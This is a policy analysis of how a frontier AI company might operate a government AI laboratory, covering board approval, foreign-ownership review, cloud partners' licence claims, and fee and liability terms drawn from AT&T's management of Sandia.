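Anthropic's filing gives investors reasons to worry about its dealings with the government. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic warns that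 the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers could delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic also warns that its views on AI safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). SpaceX, which went public in June, told investors that strong relationships with federal agencies are crucial to its business (The News International, *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO*, 2026).

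A board could use these warnings to argue for or against running a laboratory. An operating contract might repair relations with the government and reassure customers. But it would also give officials more ways to hurt the company in the next dispute, such as threatening to end the contract or withhold part of the fee. Anthropic's experience suggests that its directors should take this risk seriously. OpenAI's draft filing is confidential, so its warnings aren't public yet.

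### Whether a public purpose makes approval easy

One might expect a public benefit corporation to approve a low-profit government contract without much trouble. The argument has four steps:

1. Its directors may accept less profit for the sake of a public benefit.
2. Running a government laboratory would serve that benefit.
3. Courts will rarely overturn the decision.
4. So the board can easily approve the contract.

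The legal premises are sound, because the statute clearly allows directors to give up some profit and the MPower ruling suggests that a careful board would be safe in court.

Whether the laboratory would serve the company's purpose depends on what the laboratory does. Anthropic's charter gives its purpose as building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A laboratory that tested models for dangerous abilities would fit this purpose well, but one that built autonomous weapons might not, and directors could cite the purpose as a reason to refuse.

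Directors must consider the public benefit, but they have no duty to approve any particular contract that would provide it, even if the laboratory is plainly beneficial. They could reasonably decide that their researchers would do more good working on the company's own models, and nobody outside the company could then force them to change their minds.

Investors can also make approval expensive, since some might sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock, particularly if that status became prominent again, as it had in the Pentagon dispute. But people who bought at the November offering could read beforehand that the company must balance their interests with others' and that they would have almost no control, so a single low-profit contract shouldn't surprise them much.

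The threat to stop investing is more serious. In September, OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It cut this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it expected. A company in that position would be reluctant to announce a contract that earns little. Anthropic is less exposed to this threat. Its offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), and about $79 billion of that went to the company before fees. With the $131 billion it already had, it has about $210 billion, roughly a quarter of its computing commitments. It may still need investors or lenders for part of the rest.

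Staff may be the hardest group to persuade, because they own shares and can easily leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but had to take him back within days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Staff may also welcome some public work, so a company should ask the researchers it needs before its directors vote.

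The company must also decide what happens to the shares of people who move to the laboratory. AI companies usually hand over promised shares over several years, and few researchers would move if they lost the shares they had yet to receive. But researchers who kept receiving them would have a reason to favour the parent company over the laboratory. A reasonable compromise is to honour existing promises and give later rewards in cash, tied to the laboratory's results. The company would have to pay any amount above the government's repayment limit.

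### One board's decision

Suppose the agency offers the contract for the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory to a company with Anthropic's finances and share structure, but without its dispute with the Defense Department. The laboratory would employ 1,000 people, including 200 who now work for the company. The company's board has seven directors, and the trust chooses four of them.

The directors first look for conflicts of interest. One owns a large stake in the cloud firm that expects to supply the laboratory, so that director leaves the discussion. The others can still vote, even though they own shares in the AI company.

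The contract would cost Anthropic both lost profit and salaries that the government wouldn't repay. By Mowshowitz's account, the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, its operating profit is about $7.4 billion a year. The 200 people who would move are just under 4% of its staff, so if profit fell in proportion to staff, the company would lose about $280 million a year. This is a crude estimate, because researchers' work mostly earns money in later years and the best researchers are worth far more than the average. The company would also have to cover at least $588 million a year in salaries above the government's repayment limit, if it paid all 200 people Anthropic's average.

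| Effect on the company, before any fee | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Profit lost from moving 200 people | $280 million a year |
| Pay above the repayment limit | $588 million a year |
| Total over a five-year term | $4.3 billion |
| A 5% fall in the share price | $70 billion |

The total is about 12% of the company's annual operating profit, but over five years it comes to only 0.3% of a $1.4 trillion valuation. The market's reaction could matter much more than the contract. An employee with $2 million of shares would lose about $6,000 if the price fell by 0.3%, and $100,000 if it fell by 5%. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so a 5% fall would cost each founder about $1 billion on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which may make them care less about such a loss.

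The board could refuse or accept the standard terms, but it should probably make a counteroffer. The $588 million for salaries is a subsidy to the agency, which could remove most of it by approving exceptions to the repayment limit. Directors would struggle to explain how the public benefits from the company paying it. They could ask for those exceptions, a cap of 200 on the number of staff who move, and a written list of uses that the company won't support. The direct cost would then fall to about $1.4 billion over five years, or 0.1% of the company's value, before counting any fee.

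If the agency accepts, the directors should record in the minutes how they weighed all three interests, as Greco and Guarnera advise. They should also prepare a public explanation for investors, much as AT&T asked for a statement to its stockholders when it took on Sandia. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could still sue, but would probably lose.

The same offer might be easier for Alphabet, even though its directors have no public purpose to rely on. Alphabet made more than $100 billion in profit in 2025, and $868 million a year would be less than 1% of that. Its directors would need to identify a plausible long-term benefit to shareholders, which isn't hard for a company that already sells cloud services to the government. A company's size and its founders' support may therefore matter more than its legal form.

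### If the board refuses

The government could try to take control without the board's consent. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, points out that the Constitution requires fair payment for any property the government takes, including company shares, but doesn't otherwise limit what it can take. Porcaro thinks the government might gain control of Anthropic for much less than its $1.4 trillion target valuation.

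The government could do this by taking the two special shares. Neither carries a right to profits, so the government could argue that they are worth little, even though the trust's share elects most of the board. The owners would reply that control of a trillion-dollar company is valuable, and a court might agree. The government would also need legal authority to take the shares. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

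Seizing a company would be a poor way to get an operator, even if it cost little, because the researchers could still resign. An agency that can't persuade the directors should improve its offer or build its own staff.

### The foreign-ownership review

A company needs a facility clearance, the government's approval to handle secrets, before it can do classified work. Before granting one, officials must review the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. They check whether a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The Defense Department runs most of these reviews, and the Energy Department runs its own. A laboratory that does no classified work can avoid the review.

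The company fills in a standard questionnaire. It must report any foreign owner of at least 5% of any class of its shares, any foreigner with the power to choose directors, and any directors or senior managers who aren't US citizens. It must also report debts and agreements with foreigners, and whether it gets at least 5% of its revenue from one foreign source or 30% from all of them together. A "yes" doesn't disqualify the company. Officials consider the answers together and decide what protection they need:

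| What the foreign investor has | Usual measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, but no right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board promises to keep the investor away from secrets |
| A right to a board seat, but not control | Security control agreement | The investor keeps its seat; US citizens with clearances oversee security |
| Control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a limited say; the most sensitive work may need extra approval |
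| Control, with highly sensitive work | Proxy agreement or voting trust | US citizens with clearances exercise nearly all the investor's votes |

These measures can work even for a company that foreigners own outright. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms company, does a lot of classified work under a special security agreement. The law is stricter about companies that a foreign government controls. Unless the department grants a waiver, they can't receive contracts involving the most sensitive kinds of information from the Defense Department or the Energy Department's national security programmes.

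OpenAI would have to report SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, which owned about 11% of it at the end of 2025. SoftBank can't choose directors, because OpenAI's foundation appoints them, so a board resolution might be enough if the shares were its only tie to the company. But SoftBank also helps finance OpenAI's data centres and has a joint venture with it in Japan. Reviewers should probably worry more about these ties than about the shares, since a company that depends on an investor for computing may listen to that investor regardless of the investor's voting rights. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has also invested in OpenAI.

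Anthropic has similar investors. In February 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, partly from MGX and state funds in Singapore and Qatar. Many investors shared the round, which bought about 8% of the company, so no one fund is likely to have gained much influence from it. The voting structure also limits their influence, because a foreign fund with 5% of the publicly traded class would have only about 2.5% of the general vote. The company would still have to report that holding. Now that Anthropic is listed, it can't choose who buys its shares and would have to watch for new foreign holders.

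Alphabet's shares are widely held and its American founders control the votes, but about half its revenue comes from outside the United States, well above the 30% threshold, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Foreign citizens normally can't get a security clearance, so if much of the expertise that made Google attractive belongs to researchers in Britain, a classified laboratory could use only part of it.

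None of these investments seems likely to disqualify a company. OpenAI and Google already have agreements for classified work, and OpenAI has engineers with clearances, so officials have presumably examined some of their foreign ties. Officials would need to review a company more closely before it ran a laboratory, because it would know how the government's models work and where they are weakest.

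A subsidiary helps, since its board can consist entirely of US citizens with clearances. But its parent must either hold a clearance at least as high or agree to be formally excluded from the classified information. An excluded parent can't properly supervise the classified research it has guaranteed. The agency should therefore require a small group of the parent's executives to obtain clearances before the contract begins. It should also treat late reporting of a new foreign loan or board appointment as a serious warning, even if the loan or appointment turns out to be harmless.

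## Settling who may use the models: cloud partners' rights and government rights

An operator's earlier contracts limit the rights it can give the government. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let cloud firms use or sell their models, partly in return for chips and money. An exclusive licence may prevent the operator from licensing the government at all, while a non-exclusive one only prevents it from promising the government sole use. An agency that wants sole control of what it pays for therefore has to check the operator's existing contracts before drafting its own.

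### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's work

Microsoft and OpenAI announced revised terms in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and an amendment in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). They published only summaries of the contracts, and they don't appear to have announced any change since.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Licence through 2032, not exclusive |
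| Research methods | Until experts verify AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Models built after AGI | Included, with "appropriate safety guardrails" | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell | Paid connections for other firms' software only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a cap |
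| Azure purchases | $250 billion more | Not mentioned |

The end of Microsoft's exclusivity helps a government laboratory most. OpenAI can now grant others rights comparable to Microsoft's without breaching their agreement, as PPC Land points out, so it could license a model to an agency. But Microsoft's licence lasts another six years.

The October 2025 definition of research covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, and models "intended for internal deployment or research only". For other models, the weights, designs and code for running and fine-tuning them didn't count as research, and Microsoft kept its rights to them. By the end of 2030, Microsoft could therefore lose its claim to a model that OpenAI never sold, two years before it would lose its claim to an ordinary product. It is unclear whether this distinction survived the April amendment.

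The exception for national security customers let OpenAI serve them on any cloud, but it didn't remove any model from Microsoft's licence. A laboratory under the Commerce Department might not have qualified for it. The exception probably makes little difference now that OpenAI can sell everything on any cloud.

OpenAI has since made promises to Amazon as well. In February 2026 Amazon became the only outside cloud firm that can distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Amazon also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. A laboratory that ran Frontier on its own machines might not breach the distribution arrangement, because it wouldn't be using an outside cloud, but an official should confirm this.

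### What Amazon and Google hold at Anthropic

Much less is public about who may use Anthropic's models. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the 33 exhibits filed with the company's October prospectus. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chipmaker Broadcom, with many commercial details redacted, but apparently no licence for a cloud firm to use Anthropic's models.

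Such rights must exist in some form, because cloud firms' marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). A firm that only resells access needs far fewer rights than Microsoft has at OpenAI. However, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and reported in January 2025 that such partnerships give cloud firms sensitive technical information that others may not be able to get. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the partners share, among other things, intellectual property relating to the developers' models. These findings cover the partnerships as a group, so they don't show what Amazon or Google could do with a future Anthropic model.

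The financing terms could also discourage Anthropic from running a laboratory. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which are redacted in the filing. If Anthropic moved some of its best researchers to government work and sales grew more slowly, it might miss a target. An agency considering Anthropic should ask to read the unredacted agreements, under a promise of confidentiality, before it negotiates anything else.

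### Computing the companies have already bought

Anthropic has also promised three cloud firms minimum payments, which it owes whether or not it uses the computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the figures from the November version of its filing:

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
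| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic can end these contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft capacity that arrives late or not at all. Otherwise it owes about $34 billion a year, more than three times the illustrative laboratory's annual budget of $10 billion. Its total purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion by the 10 November filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

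OpenAI's position is harder to judge. Newsfilter reported that the company told investors its estimated computing commitments through 2030 came to about $665 billion. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts, including the $250 billion for Azure, and notes that most have no published cancellation terms.

These commitments don't by themselves stop a company from running a laboratory on government chips. Microsoft, for example, gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing in October 2025. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic must pay for its computing even if business is poor, and that its customers can leave at any time. A company with spare capacity would want the laboratory to rent it. That is a conflict of interest, and the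 rental could also put the government's weights on the machines of a firm that claims a right to use those weights. A government-owned site would at least keep the weights off that firm's machines.

Google DeepMind has the simplest position because its parent, Alphabet, owns the cloud business, designs its own chips and controls the models, so no outside cloud provider has to agree. But Google Cloud would have as much commercial interest in a good model as Microsoft does, so the agency should have Alphabet give up any claim on behalf of all its subsidiaries. The agency could probably settle the main terms with Alphabet alone, but it would still need to check Alphabet's contracts with customers such as Apple, which has arranged to base some of its own models on Google's Gemini.

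### What an operating contract normally gives the government

The Energy Department's usual data clause gives the government ownership of the data and software first produced under the contract, along with the right to inspect them and demand copies. The operator may use the data for its own business, subject to the contract's security and patent terms. Under the version for laboratories that transfer technology to industry, the operator can ask permission to hold the copyright in software, and the government keeps a free licence.

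The operator can own new inventions, as at Sandia, but the government gets a free licence to use them. The department's patent clauses for profit-making operators also contain a "facilities license" for inventions the operator owned before it arrived. If the operator uses one of them to run the site, the government can keep using it there permanently, and so can any later operator. A departing operator therefore can't use an old patent to shut the site down, but the licence doesn't require it to reveal a trade secret.

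The data clause also covers confidential software that the operator developed at its own expense. If the operator uses such software in its work for the laboratory, the government gets an irrevocable free licence to it. As long as the operator marks the software properly, the government can generally use it only on the computers it was acquired for or their replacements. The government can modify the software, but the same limits apply to the modified version. The parties can exempt particular items from the licence. An AI company would almost certainly want to exempt its best weights and its training code, so the list of exemptions may be the most important part of the contract.

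The table applies these terms to an AI laboratory, assuming that the contract names weights as software or data.

| | Government's usual rights | Operator's usual rights | Cloud partner's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained at the laboratory | Ownership | Can use them commercially, subject to security rules | Weak while the government is the owner |
| Weights brought in | A licence, mostly for the laboratory's machines, unless exempt | Keeps ownership | Existing rights continue |
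| Methods developed at the laboratory | Owns the records and code; free licence to patents | Can patent and reuse them | Stronger once the company reuses them in its own models |
| Methods brought in | Limited use of confidential documents; patent licence for the site | Keeps ownership | Existing rights continue |

Methods are the hardest to control. Suppose OpenAI's staff at the laboratory find a cheaper way to train models, and OpenAI uses it for a new version of ChatGPT. The method would then be among the confidential methods behan OpenAI product, which is roughly what Microsoft's research rights covered in October 2025. Microsoft could learn it from OpenAI even if the government owned every file at the laboratory.

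Classification would block this route for some work, because OpenAI and Microsoft can share classified information only with people who have both clearance and a need to know. Classification would also limit whom the laboratory could hire and what it could publish. For unclassified methods, the agency could require OpenAI to wait, perhaps for a year, before using them commercially. A longer ban would be very hard to enforce on people who remember the methods.

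### OpenAI as operator of the example laboratory

Suppose the agency starts setting up the illustrative laboratory in January 2027 and an OpenAI subsidiary takes over as operator in November 2028, after 18 months of setup and a four-month transition. If the laboratory trains its first large model from scratch in early 2029, Microsoft's licence will still have nearly four years left.

Microsoft's licence covers OpenAI's intellectual property in models and products. If the government owns the weights as soon as the laboratory produces them, they never belong to OpenAI, so the licence probably doesn't cover them. But OpenAI may have promised Microsoft rights in everything that it or its subsidiaries develop, whoever owns the result. In that case, OpenAI would break the promise by signing the operating contract. Microsoft could sue OpenAI for damages, but would find it much harder to get the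 weights from the government.

OpenAI could also accidentally bring the model within Microsoft's licence by asking for the copyright in the laboratory's software. If the agency agreed, the model might become OpenAI's property. The contract should therefore bar OpenAI from requesting copyright in the weights and training code.

The answer changes if the laboratory fine-tunes an OpenAI model that Microsoft already licenses. Microsoft would keep its rights in the original, and the government's version would consist largely of the same material. Microsoft might not be able to demand the government's adjustments, but the government couldn't claim to be the model's only user.

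OpenAI might argue that a model used only inside the laboratory is for "internal deployment or research only", a term in its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft. If that part of the agreement is still in force, Microsoft's claim would end by the end of 2030, less than two years after the model is trained. But "internal" probably means internal to OpenAI, and most of a government laboratory's users would work for someone else.

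Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose its rights to research methods, but not to models, once AGI was verified. OpenAI would have to declare that it had reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. If the evidence were a classified model at the laboratory, every panel member would need a clearance, which could make verification awkward to arrange. OpenAI would gain from declaring AGI early, so the agency shouldn't let any of its own rights depend on that declaration.

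OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless, in the April wording, Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". A model that stays on government machines may not count as a product. But if OpenAI later sold a version to the public, Microsoft could expect to offer it first. The agency should decide in advance whether OpenAI may sell such a version.

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC report cited by Quartz (2026). If OpenAI ran a laboratory and the costs the government repaid counted as revenue, it would owe Microsoft $2 billion on a full year's budget of $10 billion. If only a fee of Sandia's size, about $20 million, counted, it would owe about $4 million. The payments run through 2030 and are capped at a total the companies haven't published. The operating contract should state that the government won't reimburse OpenAI for any of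 these payments.

A model that the laboratory trains from scratch would therefore probably fall outside Microsoft's licence, provided the contract gives the government ownership from the start. That is a reading of two short announcements, though, and the full agreement could contradict it. An official should get written answers to five questions from both companies:

- Does the licence cover models that OpenAI or its subsidiaries develop for someone else?
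- Do the October 2025 research terms still apply?
- Can Microsoft keep using models after 2032 if it received them earlier?
- Does money from an operating contract count as revenue?
- Who decides which safety guardrails apply to Microsoft's use of models built after AGI?

### Clearing the partner's claim

The simplest remedy is for Microsoft to waive any claim to the laboratory's weights, code or methods. It has narrowed its rights before, agreeing in October 2025 to exclude OpenAI's consumer hardware and giving up exclusivity six months later. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October agreement, so it has some reason not to obstruct a contract that OpenAI wants.

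It is hard to predict what Microsoft would want in return for giving up its access. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. The laboratory would take a year to spend that much, so the promise of some Azure business would hardly tempt Microsoft. Microsoft would care more about losing access to what might be OpenAI's best work. It might fairly readily give up access to weights that stay on a classified site, but resist giving up access to unclassified methods.

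Putting the work in a separate company is less reliable. A large licence often binds the subsidiaries that a company controls, so a wholly owned OpenAI subsidiary may be no better protected than OpenAI itself. A joint company in which OpenAI held a minority might not be bound, but it would still need OpenAI's existing methods, which Microsoft's rights may cover.

Staff employment agreements can also undo the separation. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had promised to assign inventions to the university, then signed a form that immediately assigned them to a company. The Supreme Court ruled that federal funding didn't automatically give Stanford ownership, and the university lost its patent claim against the company's successor. Researchers on loan from OpenAI could cause a similar dispute if their old agreements automatically gave OpenAI what they invented. The laboratory's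 operator should employ them directly, and they and OpenAI should sign new assignments before work begins.

Training a new model from scratch avoids inheriting licence restrictions on the weights, but not on the methods. It could also cost as much as a year's budget, on Belfield's projections. The laboratory could save money by starting from an open-weight model whose licence allows government use. It would be some months behind the best models, but the government's right to keep using it would be secure.

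The government could also use its legal powers and pay compensation. Federal law already lets the government and contractors it authorises use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't stop the use. But this law doesn't make a company hand over secret weights, and it doesn't stop a partner from using a model it has already licensed. To do either, the government would probably need specific authority from Congress. It might also have to pay for any secrets it took, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property.

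The government might not have to compensate a cloud partner for a lost contract. It requisitioned a steel company's entire 1918 output of steel plate, so a customer lost a valuable right to buy some of it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court decided that the government owed the customer nothing, because requisitioning the steel had frustrated the contract but not taken it. By the same reasoning, Microsoft might get no compensation if the government took over a model that OpenAI had promised it. Microsoft would have a better case if the government cancelled its licence directly. Either way, the dispute could last for years, and the government would be fighting a company that supplies much of the government's software and cloud computing.

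A waiver is worth paying for, even if the laboratory also trains its models from scratch. Before the agency chooses an operator, it should require every bidder to produce signed waivers from its cloud partners, because a partner can ask for much more in return for a waiver once the laboratory depends on the winner. If a bidder can't get a waiver, the agency should assume that the partner believes it has a claim.

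## Setting the fee and the liability terms: AT&T's unpaid management of Sandia and later paid contracts

Once the bidders have their waivers, the agency has to settle what the operator earns and who pays if something goes wrong. These terms are linked because a company with good protection against losses can accept a lower fee. In the extreme case, AT&T ran Sandia for nearly 44 years without a fee, while the government carried almost all the risk.

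### How AT&T came to run Sandia

Sandia began in 1945 as the part of Los Alamos that assembled bombs. The University of California, which managed both, thought weapons work unsuitable for a university in peacetime and wanted to give Sandia up. According to *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman, 1988), a history that Sandia published while AT&T still ran it, the military and the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, had Mervin Kelly of Bell Laboratories study the site. His study supported the case for industrial management. The commission considered several firms and chose AT&T, Kelly's employer.

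The commission also drafted a letter for President Truman to send. On 13 May 1949 Truman (1949) told Leroy Wilson, AT&T's president, that the company had "an opportunity to render an exceptional service in the national interest".

The request was awkward for Wilson because the Justice Department had sued AT&T under the Sherman Act in January, seeking to separate it from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The commission wanted AT&T because it combined Western Electric's factories with Bell Laboratories' research. When officials visited Wilson at home on 30 May, he asked for an assurance that the contract wouldn't count against AT&T in court. He also insisted that AT&T receive no fee or profit. Critics had called the chemical company DuPont a "merchant of death" for its profits from gunpowder in the First World War, and AT&T risked the same criticism.

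A week later, Justice Department officials told the commission's lawyers that they saw no antitrust reason to avoid AT&T. Wilson still wanted the record to show that the government had approached AT&T, and he wanted the president personally to know about his concerns. He formally accepted on 1 July. Sandia Corporation, a new subsidiary of Western Electric, took over the laboratory on 1 November.

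### The terms of the 1949 contract

Some officials disliked the idea of an unpaid operator. General James McCormack, who headed the commission's military division, wanted a fee so that the commission could criticise the work and "make AT&T pay for blunders". Fred Lack, a Western Electric vice president, refused. He argued that a company that took no fee should have more freedom, and he wanted a contract of about one page that required only "good industrial practice".

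The final contract was longer, but it kept that phrase as its main standard. The parties later replaced it with Western Electric's own practices. This gave the laboratory a lot of flexibility, but it also meant that its work was judged by what the company normally did.

Sandia Corporation started with $1,000 of capital, the legal minimum, and put it into US savings bonds. According to a story Furman repeats, staff once showed a visiting US marshal a box containing the $1,000 bond and explained that it was everything the corporation owned. With so little capital, the corporation would have needed someone else to pay any damages it owed after losing a lawsuit.

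AT&T contributed few people to Sandia. When it took over, 14 of the laboratory's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System (AT&T and its companies). There were about 70 in April 1953 and 13 in 1987, when the laboratory employed 8,200. They mostly held senior posts, and all nine of Sandia's presidents up to 1988 came from Bell Laboratories or Western Electric.

The commission decided who would own inventions made at Sandia. AT&T got a non-exclusive licence to the government's patents on the laboratory's inventions, and let the government use Western Electric's patents in atomic weapons for free. AT&T also agreed not to profit from selling to the laboratory, except for communications equipment. A new contract removed this restriction in October 1983, shortly before AT&T's break-up, and let the company sell to Sandia with the government's approval. Furman found that the change had made little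 difference by 1988.

In return, AT&T got nearly complete protection against losses. The government repaid every cost except those caused by the "willful misconduct or bad faith" of the corporation's controlling officers. It also agreed to pay outsiders' claims for injury or damage, even if AT&T's staff had been negligent.

AT&T announced in May 1992 that it would not seek another term managing Sandia (Sandia Lab News, *AT&T's Departure*, 1992). DOE chose Martin Marietta to replace it (Physics Today, *To Replace AT&T at Sandia, DOE Picks Martin Marietta*). Martin Marietta took over in October 1993 and later became part of Lockheed Martin.

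### What AT&T got instead of money

On 15 August 1949 Wilson wrote a note for his files about a conversation with David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Lilienthal had told him that the president saw no reason for AT&T to worry about the antitrust suit. Wilson added that Lilienthal had hinted that the Justice Department had no plans to press the case.

Furman doesn't think AT&T traded its services for help with the suit. In Furman's view, the company had little to gain except goodwill, and if it expected the Justice Department to drop the case, it was badly disappointed. The dates partly support this view, since Wilson wrote the note six weeks after he accepted the job. But AT&T could still have backed out then, because the parties didn't sign the contract until October. The note is also weak evidence for a bargain because it records only Wilson's impression of a hint.

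AT&T's defence work did help it later. In March 1952 the defence secretary, Robert Lovett, asked the attorney general to postpone the suit until after the Korean War, because a trial would take key people away from Bell Laboratories' military projects. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, write that AT&T obtained a freeze, but the House Judiciary Committee's *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) reports that the attorney general refused in April, and quotes his reasons. Furman also describes a refusal, so the committee is probably right.

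The next administration was friendlier. In June 1953 Herbert Brownell, the new attorney general, told AT&T's general counsel that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Soon afterwards Charles Wilson, by then defence secretary, wrote to Brownell urging him to settle without splitting off Western Electric. According to the House Judiciary Committee, Kelly had drafted the letter. Kelly, who had studied Sandia in 1949, was now president of Bell Laboratories, which had kept paying him during his five months as a Defense Department consultant.

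The case ended in January 1956 with a settlement that let AT&T keep Western Electric. The two Justice Department lawyers in charge refused to sign it. The settlement did require AT&T to leave nearly all business outside regulated communications and to let most other companies use its existing patents for free. Watzinger and colleagues count 7,820 such patents and estimate that the number of inventions by other companies that built on them rose by 17% in the first five years. The increase came entirely from outside the telephone equipment industry, where AT&T still bought from itself.

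It is hard to know how much Sandia contributed to this result. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* lists it alongside missiles and an air-defence project as work that had made AT&T indispensable to the Defense Department, so AT&T would have had powerful supporters there even without Sandia. The committee's account isn't neutral, since the committee was arguing for a bill to restrict the regional telephone companies that came out of the Bell System. Most likely, AT&T took the job without a firm promise, and its defence work as a whole then gave the government a reason to leave the company intact, including Western Electric, which was worth far more to AT&T than any fee for running Sandia.

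An AI company could benefit in the same way. In two Justice Department cases, federal courts found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search (2024) and advertising technology (2025). If Google ran a laboratory for free, the agency that depended on it would have a reason to oppose any remedy that might disrupt the work. The operating contract should state that the company gets no special treatment from other parts of government. The agency should also publish anything it writes to regulators or prosecutors on the operator's behalf, since a letter like Charles Wilson's would be a clear sign that the company was getting something in return for its free service.

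### DuPont's one-dollar fee

DuPont had already worked without profit during the Second World War, when it built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state for a fee of $1. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, DuPont's directors feared that the project would fail, that an accident could devastate the area, and that the public would again accuse the company of profiting from war.

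DuPont refused both profit and patent rights, and its one-dollar fee was included for purely legal reasons. The government accepted responsibility for the unusual hazards, and President Roosevelt initialled a letter confirming this. Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example* quotes an account of these terms, apparently by General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project.

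In 1950 DuPont agreed to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb programme for another one-dollar fee. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reports that the company hadn't wanted the job and was facing three government antitrust suits. The government would again repay all of DuPont's costs, including its employees' salaries.

AT&T and DuPont gave up profit, but they didn't have to pay to work for the government, because it repaid salaries in full. Their offers would be hard to copy under the current limit on repaid salaries. An AI company that ran the illustrative $10-billion-a-year laboratory without a fee would lose at least $588 million a year.

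### What Sandia's later operators earned

Sandia's operators have earned fees since AT&T left, but the fees have been small for a laboratory of its size. A two-year contract extension for Lockheed Martin raised the guaranteed part of the fee by $6.7 million and cut most of the performance-based part (Jacobson 2014, *In Sandia Extension, NNSA Ups Available Fixed Fee*). The Honeywell figures come from the Department of Energy's 2017 contract.

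| Operator and period | Maximum annual fee | Part that depends on performance |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1949–1993 | None | None |
| Lockheed Martin, before the 2014 extension | About $28.1 million | $9.8 million (35%) |
| Lockheed Martin, fiscal 2015 | $27.8 million | $2.8 million (10%) |
| Honeywell, first year | $20.4 million | $5.8 million (29%) |
| Honeywell, last option year | $24.8 million | $7.1 million (29%) |

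Lockheed Martin actually earned $26 million for 2014, according to Chemistry World. Honeywell's maximum grows by about 2% a year.

The 2014 extension revived the disagreement between McCormack and Lack. Bruce Held, a recent acting head of the weapons agency NNSA, suggested that the high fees at Los Alamos and Livermore weren't motivating good performance. The energy secretary wanted lower fees and operators that worked more in the public interest. Industry officials replied that a lower fee would have to come with less risk. One asked Jacobson how the agency could "bring the hammer down" on a company that would be paid however it performed.

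Held was probably right about ordinary performance. Honeywell would have lost about $580,000 if its performance score had fallen by ten points in the first year, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue. The score may matter more than the money, because it affects whether the agency extends the contract, and other customers can read the results.

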